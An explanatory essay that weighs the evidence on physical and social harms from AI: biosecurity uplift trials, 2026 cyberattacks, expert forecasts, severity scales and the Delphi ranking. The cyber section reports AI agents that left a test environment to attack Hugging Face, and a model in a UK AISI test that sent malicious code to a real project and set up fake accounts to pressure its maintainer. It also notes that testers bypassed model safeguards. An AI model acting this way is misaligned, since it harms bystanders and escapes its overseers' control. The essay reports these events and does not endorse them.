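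Counts of AI incidents are a poor guide to how much of the harm from AI is physical, or at least tangible, because they depend on how incidents are reported. The best-known database, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news reports and held a little over 1,000 incidents of every kind in mid-2025. By then, NHTSA's order had produced more reports than that about automated driving in the United States alone. The difference comes from a legal duty to report, so it doesn't show that cars cause most of the harm.

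News coverage distorts the shares in a similar way. Suppose that AI causes 10 deaths and 10,000 unfair job rejections in a year, and that journalists report nine of the deaths and ten of the rejections. Deaths would make up 47 percent of the database but only 0.1 percent of the actual harms. Cyberattacks, by contrast, may be underreported, because a company that has repelled an intruder has good reasons to keep quiet. An incident database can therefore prove that a kind of harm occurs, but its percentages mostly measure what people report.

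Crash reporting may continue for cars, at least. NHTSA has proposed extending its order for three years, and Consumer Reports supports the extension in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

No one has recorded a biological attack that depended on AI, so researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI would help someone carry one out. The largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.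 Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

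AI did seem to help people along the way. Participants who had it got further at nearly every stage, and 69 percent of them succeeded on the easiest core task, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

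That is a fair reading, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. It tested only beginners, and people with training might gain more because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

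Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, was a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Experiments at a computer have had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight kinds of difficult biology problems. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. On many problems the models did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

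The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports a similar result for written plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible laboratory protocol. If 20 percent of people would succeed without AI, those odds mean that 54 percent would succeed with it, which is 2.7 times as many, not 4.7 times.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Whether the reassuring laboratory result will last depends on the reason for this difference.

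### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Participants in the 2025 trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a better chatbot will not remove it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by checking the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at one task that began with planning at a computer and ended with manual work. The original analysis had implied that 56 people in the AI group planned correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part was therefore as high as 41 percent, roughly double what the original analysis had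 implied. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

The people who planned correctly may also have been the most skilled with their hands, so 41 percent could be too high for everyone else. But the reanalysis still weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, because part of the barrier was the quality of the models, which has improved since. The trial now needs to be repeated with current models and with some trained biologists among the participants.

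Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and at RAND wrote the reanalysis. Other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' inexperience as a defence.

Automation could also remove some of the manual work. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still had to set up AutoDNA, supply it and deal with equipment failures, and that the demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. AutoDNA's designers have not shown that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

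### From uplift to the probability of an attack

The yearly probability of a successful attack is roughly the number of serious attempts each year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would not be enough to calculate it. As an invented example, if somebody makes a serious attempt once every ten years and has a 1 percent chance of success, the yearly probability is 0.1 percent. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the probability rises to 0.14 percent. If AI also leads ten times as many people to try, it rises to 1.4 percent. Laboratory trials measure the chance of success but not the number of attempts, which could matter more.

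The historical record of biological attacks is short. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used a nerve agent instead. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. These cases may mean that biological attacks are hard even for capable groups, or that the danger comes mainly from trained people, whom the trials have hardly studied.

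An international panel of experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

Evidence about cyberattacks is more direct, because attackers already use AI and the targets sometimes publish what happened. Capabilities have also improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they completed about half, and one had completed tasks that normally require an expert with ten years' experience. The models still struggled to carry out a long sequence of steps in a simulated network.

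The international report, published in February 2026, was similarly cautious. TechInformed covered it under the headline *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The finding was limited to reliable attacks, but it was soon outdated. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

In the same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the episode in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the episode does not show how the public product behaves. But when they reran the scenario and told the model that its target was a real bystander,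 it attacked just as often.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that protect internet traffic. The companies kept the details secret and saw no immediate threat to the public. The connection with physical damage is indirect, since many older industrial controllers accept commands without encryption.

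| Event in 2026 | AI's part | Physical damage |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, January | A person used Claude and GPT models to write tools and search the network | None found |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Agents left a test and attacked another company | None reported |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, July | A model attacked a real software project | None |
| Attacks on water systems in several US states, July | Unknown | Some utilities told customers to boil water |
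| Preparations against Siemens controllers, August | Attackers used AI-generated scripts | None reported in the warning |
| Flaws in cryptography, December | Unreleased models found them | None reported |

The only event in the table that disrupted anyone's water supply is one in which nobody has established that AI played a part.

Earlier cyberattacks have caused physical harm, but rarely. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later concluded that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death.

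Governments were behind the most destructive of these attacks, and they had skilled staff and months to prepare. Dragos and the NSA have both described AI reducing the expertise and time an intruder needs, so more groups may now be able to try. An AI-assisted attack that injures people therefore seems considerably more likely in the next few years than a pandemic created with AI. But it would probably kill far fewer people, because operators can often switch to manual control, whereas a contagious pathogen keeps spreading.

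### What forecasters expect

The usual baseline for longer-term estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The others were mostly experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and similar subjects. All participants made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams. After months of this, the superforecasters and the experts still disagreed sharply about AI.

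A catastrophe, in the tournament, meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Other forecasts use quite different definitions.

| Forecasters | Event | Period | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | No date | 5% |
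| Biosecurity and biology experts, 2025 | People cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 | Each year | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a difficult test |

The third row, from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers, covers more than physical harm. It also includes humanity losing control of its future, which could happen without anyone being injured. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, far above the tournament's figures. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent.

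Even by the superforecasters' estimate, the expected harm is large. A 2.13 percent chance of losing ten percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, comes to 17 million expected deaths, or about 220,000 a year until 2100. By that estimate, AI catastrophe is a larger problem than all the crashes that companies have reported to NHTSA.

There are good reasons not to rely so heavily on forecasts of extinction from AI. People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the institute asked the public for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, the typical answer was a few percent. When it asked a similar group for odds and gave examples of rare events, the typical answer was below one in ten million. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but nobody has a track record of predicting the end of civilisation.

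The tournament's shorter-term questions allow a partial check on the forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress on this and several other tests. The experts did somewhat better, but this is weak evidence for their gloomier view of the risks, because the institute found that participants who were more accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about catastrophe.

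For the 2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, experts and superforecasters expected far more novices to succeed than did. So forecasters have underestimated how fast models would improve and overestimated what beginners would do with them in a laboratory. An estimate of catastrophic risk needs both judgements, and the first error tends to make it too low while the second tends to make it too high.

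The 2025 biosecurity forecast, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most useful for policy because it concerns a specific event and change in AI. Most of the experts expected that models would not match top virologists on SecureBio's test until after 2030. SecureBio found a model that did so in April 2025, only a few months after the experts had answered. Taken literally, their answers meant that the yearly risk of a major epidemic caused by people had risen fivefold. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent. They may be wrong about all of this, but their forecast gives legislators specific measures to consider.

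### Limits outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed sceptical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will become very capable, but compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to change too. A powerful method has little effect until someone builds a product with it and others adopt it. In dangerous settings, such as hospitals or power stations, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

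They apply similar reasoning to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. An email provider can more easily stop the fraud because it can see that the same message, with a link to a fake bank, has gone to thousands of people. The comparable defences against a biological attack are checks on people who buy materials, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines. If these defences work, a model can give useful advice to malicious people without a disaster following.

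Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Richards and colleagues similarly argue that restricting the publication of models might reduce the danger from a rogue AI but also hinder transparency and entrench monopolies.

By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. They describe aligning models as one defence among many and argue that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

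This is a strong argument against treating a test score as a forecast of deaths, and the 2025 laboratory trial supports it. It also has a practical advantage, because most resilience measures are worth having even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. For example, being able to run pumps by hand helps a water utility after a storm as well as after a cyberattack.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why people read the essay, but it does not address its reasoning.

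A better reply is that slow institutions hold back defenders at least as much as attackers. A utility needs a budget, a procurement process and approval from a safety board to replace its controllers, and may keep the old ones for 20 years, while a criminal can attack it with a new model without any of these. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore much less reassuring about sabotage than about accidents in hospitals.

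The UK AI Security Institute thinks safeguards on the best models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most attackers cannot yet use it. It found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, although bypassing one system's safeguards took an expert more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a system released six months earlier. Anybody can remove the safeguards from an open model, and in 2025 open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap sets the length of the buffer, a government that begins to stockpile vaccines when the capability appears will finish too late. Resilience is therefore a good policy only for governments that start before the evidence of danger is complete. In the meantime, restrictions on models have some value because they give governments more time to prepare.

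### The claim that models can hardly kill anyone

Companies now connect language models to tools that run code, send messages and operate laboratory equipment. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Monterrey utility show how far models can go beyond producing text, and the suicide lawsuits allege that text alone can contribute to a death. In 2024, when California was debating SB 1047, a common objection was that language models only produce text and could hardly cause a death. That was a reasonable description of most products at the time, but it is now out of date.

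The sceptics of 2024 can still point out that no known attack that killed many people has depended on a language model. This counts against anyone who expected a disaster by now, but it is weak evidence against the more moderate estimates, which imply that most years would pass without such an attack.

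## How harms are scored, and how experts and the public rank them

To decide whether to worry more about AI-assisted attacks or biased hiring, a government needs a scale that can measure both, even if it can forecast the attacks perfectly. Several such scales exist, and the choice between them can determine which harm ranks first.

### Ways to put unlike harms on one scale

Harms can be ranked by expected harm only if they are measured in the same unit. Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years people spend in poor health. Each year in poor health is first multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares causes of death and illness worldwide, based its weights on the answers of about 30,000 people, most of whom judged which of two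 imaginary patients was healthier. It gives moderate anxiety a weight of about 0.13.

Suppose one person dies at 40 who would have lived to 80, and another has moderate anxiety for six months after a false accusation of benefit fraud. The first loses 40 years. Moderate anxiety has a weight of 0.13, so the second loses 0.13 × 0.5, or 0.065 of a year. On this scale, about 615 such accusations are as bad as one death.

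This measure suits a case like Robodebt better than a count of deaths, because it includes the distress of people who survived. But it doesn't count unfairness itself. If a biased tool rejects a Black applicant who isn't distressed and takes another job the same week, he has lost no healthy life, so anyone who thinks the employer still wronged him needs another scale to count that wrong.

A simple total also ignores who suffers. Prioritarians, who include the philosopher Derek Parfit, believe that helping people matters more the worse off they are. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending applies a similar idea to money, treating a pound as worth about two and a half times as much to someone on half the median income as to someone on the median. Guidance issued in 2023 let American regulators use similar weights, but President Trump ordered it withdrawn in January 2025. Such weights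 would move a faulty welfare system up the list, because most of its victims are poor, but they would also move up an attack that poisoned a poor town's water.

Other rules forbid weighing certain rights against anything else. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, holding that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties precedence over economic gains of any size. He called this ordering "lexical" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

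Absolute rules make the most sense for deliberate acts. They are hard to apply to risks, because almost any hiring tool might discriminate and almost any software in a power station might contribute to a death. A government that always put avoiding either risk first would have to ban nearly everything.

Most AI risk assessments use severity levels instead. An assessor rates each harm from negligible to catastrophic, using a description of what each level means for that kind of harm. This is quick, and nobody has to state how many deaths are as bad as a dictatorship. Whoever writes the descriptions still makes that comparison implicitly by placing some number of deaths at the same level as a dictatorship.

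### How the EPA ranked 31 environmental problems

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had to compare very different harms. Its administrator asked roughly 75 managers and specialists to rank 31 problems, from radon gas in homes to oil spills. Their 1987 report, *Unfinished Business*, contains four separate rankings, for cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and damage to things like crops and buildings. The staff did not merge them into one list, which would have required deciding how many cancers are as bad as a dead lake, a question that could not be settled scientifically.

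The specialists ranked radon, other indoor air pollution and workers' exposure to chemicals among the larger health risks, and hazardous waste sites as medium or low. In opinion polls, the public put waste sites near the top and indoor air near the bottom. The EPA's own priorities were closer to the public's, largely because Congress had written environmental laws in response to public concern.

*Reducing Risk*, a 1990 review of the exercise by the EPA's outside scientific advisers, recommended that the agency work where it could reduce risk most and that it take ecological damage as seriously as damage to health. The first recommendation doesn't always mean working on the largest risks, since some of them are very hard to reduce.

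The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that laypeople rank risks differently from experts because they have a broader idea of risk, not simply because they are misinformed. In his group's studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the same laypeople thought nuclear power killed very few people in an average year. Their idea of risk also included whether people had chosen the danger, whether they understood it, and whether it might kill many people at once.

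*Unfinished Business* deliberately left out such considerations, and it also included little about who bore each risk. The same year, the United Church of Christ reported that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste facilities better than any other factor it tested. A risk that is small when averaged over 240 million Americans can be large for the people who live next to a waste site. Biased software can likewise be a serious problem for one group even when the average harm is small.

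An AI regulator could copy the four separate lists. If discrimination ranked near the top on the list for rights violations and near the bottom on the list for deaths, a minister would have to say openly which list mattered more.

### The 2026 Delphi study

The most ambitious attempt to put AI's harms on one scale is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see each other's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held monthly from September to November 2025.

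The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm" between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures.

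The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm. This table shows five of them, slightly shortened.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Discrimination | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
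| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million, up to a collapse of privacy |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state |

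If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached.

The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that a person could misuse or a system could use to cause harm by itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems.

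| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

On this scale, two mainly social harms, the concentration of power and the spread of false information, rank almost level with weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, five risks still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Three are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

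Discrimination and loss of privacy are in neither group of five, but the experts gave each at least a 5 percent chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030, even if pragmatic measures were taken. Taken literally, that is the chance of AI contributing to something as bad as oppression on a global scale.

The experts in the study also thought that users and the public were most exposed to AI's risks, and that developers of general-purpose models and governments were most responsible for reducing them. They thought this about most social harms as well as weapons. This gives some support to the view that a model's developer, and not only the employer who uses the model, should have duties on bias.

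### Top concerns and severity scores

In a separate question, all the experts chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6 percent each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer share a basic set of facts.

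If the experts had each picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. Weapons and cyberattacks, the risk picked most often, received only about twice that share, and almost three quarters of the experts did not pick it.

The two rankings also differ, with overreliance on AI eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity. One likely reason is that everyone could name any risk as a concern, while only people who claimed expertise in a risk scored its severity. Experts may also care about things the severity scale leaves out, as the public did in Slovic's studies.

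### Why the severity scores are so close together

The average severity hides large differences because it treats the steps between levels as equal. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding the results gives an average severity of 2.55.

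Two risks with the same score can differ greatly in expected deaths. If substantial harm means 50 deaths, severe harm 10,000, catastrophic harm 1 million and the lower levels none, the expected number of deaths from the first risk is about 51,500. A second risk, with a 45 percent chance of minor harm and a 55 percent chance of substantial harm, also scores 2.55, but its expected number of deaths is 27.5. The first risk is therefore nearly 1,900 times as deadly.

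A comment from an expert in the Delphi study who researches AI fairness shows the same effect. The expert gave discrimination a 70 percent chance of substantial harm and a 30 percent chance of severe harm. The resulting score is 3.3, only 0.19 below the highest average in the study, although the expert saw no chance of catastrophe.

The high rank of false information is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Its chance of catastrophe was 12.8 percent, compared with 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, although the margins of error overlap. The case for ranking power centralization beside weapons is stronger, because it came close to weapons on average severity, chance of catastrophe in both scenarios, and the experts' top concerns.

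### What the scales imply about the value of a life

The catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million per death, in 2024 prices.

Economists base the value of a statistical life on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not on the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death.

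| Threshold | Deaths or casualties | Money | Implied value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, start of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Delphi study, start of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi study, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| US Department of Transportation | 1 | $13.7 million | $13.7 million |

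At the official value of a life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths, and a million deaths to $13.7 trillion. So the Delphi scale gives money far too much weight relative to deaths at its top level. The value it implies for a life is also 90% lower at the catastrophic level than at the severe level. An earlier version set the catastrophic threshold even lower, at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death, until experts who tested the survey pointed out the problem.

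The experts had to use the highest level of harm that applied. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, which made it severe by deaths, but it also did about $125 billion of damage, which was enough to make it catastrophic. It would therefore be rated at the same level as a pandemic that killed 5 million people.

SB 53 has the opposite tendency. It counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and if its threshold is read as a price per casualty, either one is as bad as $20 million of damage. The Department of Transportation values a death at less than that, and an injury in its "serious" category at about a tenth of a death, or $1.4 million. California's implied figure for such an injury is about 14 times as high.

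But the thresholds in SB 53 are really alternative triggers rather than prices. Legislators can choose each one separately to catch events they consider grave enough. Suppose an attack killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage. At $20 million per death, the total would be $1.7 billion, well over the damage threshold. The law would still not count the attack as a catastrophe, because neither number is high enough by itself. If legislators had meant to set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, they would have let the two be added together.

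This defence works less well for the Delphi study, because every catastrophe adds the same amount to the average, whether the loss is in money or lives. An 11 percent chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment could mean an 11 percent chance of mass deaths or of losing $100 billion, about 0.1 percent of annual world output. The published probabilities combine both kinds of loss, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on money because it was easier to estimate.

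### Matching a dictatorship to a death toll

The scale puts permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues suggest that 100 million deaths might be a better match. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that every catastrophe from power centralization is a permanent dictatorship and that every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks kills exactly a million people. If a dictatorship is as bad as a million deaths, the expected harms are similar, equivalent to 180,000 deaths for power centralization and 210,000 for weapons and cyberattacks. If it is as bad as 100 million deaths, the expected harm from power centralization rises to the equivalent of 18 million deaths, about 86 times that from weapons and cyberattacks. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how many deaths a dictatorship is judged to equal, which forecasts can't settle.

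The lower levels contain other doubtful matches between social and physical harms. "Systemic" discrimination and election interference both count as minor, the same level as non-fatal injuries. Discrimination counts as severe only when it approaches apartheid. People who think that biased hiring across a whole country is much worse than a few broken legs would struggle to express that view on this scale.

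The scale rates privacy harms more generously. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. The scale would class that breach as severe, the same level as an event that killed several hundred thousand people. It therefore isn't consistently biased against social harm, but it probably rates discrimination too low and data breaches too high.

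The researchers adapted the scale from CSET's harm categories and an earlier set of severity levels, then tested it on six experts. They say that agreeing on better equivalents would require a separate Delphi study. Such a study should also include members of the public, because specialists know more than they do about how likely a dictatorship is, but not about how many deaths would be equally bad.

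Another problem is what to compare AI with. One participant gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that those patients miss out on transplants. The harm could be counted as all the resulting deaths, or only as the difference from the best realistic alternative, such as an expensive blood test that many of those patients might never get. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, announced the results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would have been much different if they had covered every cause of harm instead of AI alone. If not, experts may have blamed AI for disasters that could happen without it. The same doubt applies to hiring, because human managers discriminate too.

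### Who the experts were

Panelists needed two years of relevant work or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, lists professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI institutes, and risk managers at banks and other large companies. About 45 percent of the panelists worked at universities and 4 percent at leading AI companies. Men made up 68 percent of the panel, and 79 percent of panelists came from Europe or North America.

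The organisers invited some experts, found others through colleagues, and let others volunteer. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than average, and they may be especially worried about the risk they study. This could raise the scores for discrimination as well as weapons, so the size of the probabilities is more doubtful than their order.

Without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these probabilities as if the risks were independent, because they overlap. An AI-assisted pandemic, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. Even if they overlapped completely, it would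 be more than 20 percent.

Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but their definition of catastrophe usually required hundreds of millions of deaths. The Delphi study's low financial threshold probably explains part of the gap between its figures and theirs. A legislator who quoted the Delphi figures as the chance that AI will kill a million people would be misreading them.

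EPA specialists in 1987 often had poor data, but for many pollutants they could measure how much people breathed or drank. Nobody has comparable measurements for power centralization. The case for letting experts overrule the public is therefore weaker for AI than it was for radon.

The study also did not assess which measures would work or what they would cost, so its ranking cannot determine how to divide funding. The difference between the two scenarios gives a rough idea of how much measures might help. The experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics and from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points each. But they did not all have the same measures in mind, and a higher initial risk leaves more room for reduction.

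### What the public worries about

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited. When Pew asked those who saw high risks for society to explain why in their own words, the most common answer was that AI would weaken people's abilities and relationships, a social harm that most AI laws don't address.

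In an earlier pair of surveys, published in April 2025, Pew asked the public and about 1,000 AI experts similar questions. The experts were mostly authors and speakers from AI conferences, a different group from the Delphi panel. The table shows how many people were extremely or very concerned about four possible harms.

| Possible harm | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
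| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public disagreed strongly about jobs but not about bias, which worried just over half of both groups. Concern about algorithmic discrimination therefore extends beyond activists, at least in the United States. However, the survey did not require respondents to choose between harms, so they could express concern about one without giving up concern about another.

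The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Asked to rank AI against other problems, respondents placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports this result and a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group.

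The people who ran this test work in advocacy and wanted to know which messages win support. Their test shows what moves people to act, which may differ from what people think is worst. Someone may believe that extinction would be the worst possible disaster and still see no point in going to a meeting about it. In large experiments in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found that people worried more about AI's immediate harms than about extinction.

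The public does not necessarily put social harm ahead of physical harm. Trippenbach and colleagues note that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These harms were physical, but they had already happened, and they involved teenagers whom parents could imagine as their own children. People seem to respond more to how close and concrete a harm is than to whether it is physical.

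Public opinion about extinction may also have changed since then. In September 2026, after the warnings from AI researchers, about two-thirds of Americans polled saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Heavy news coverage at the time may have affected their answers. Respondents also rated this risk by itself, so the poll cannot show whether they would rank it above the risk to their jobs.

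### What AI researchers worry about

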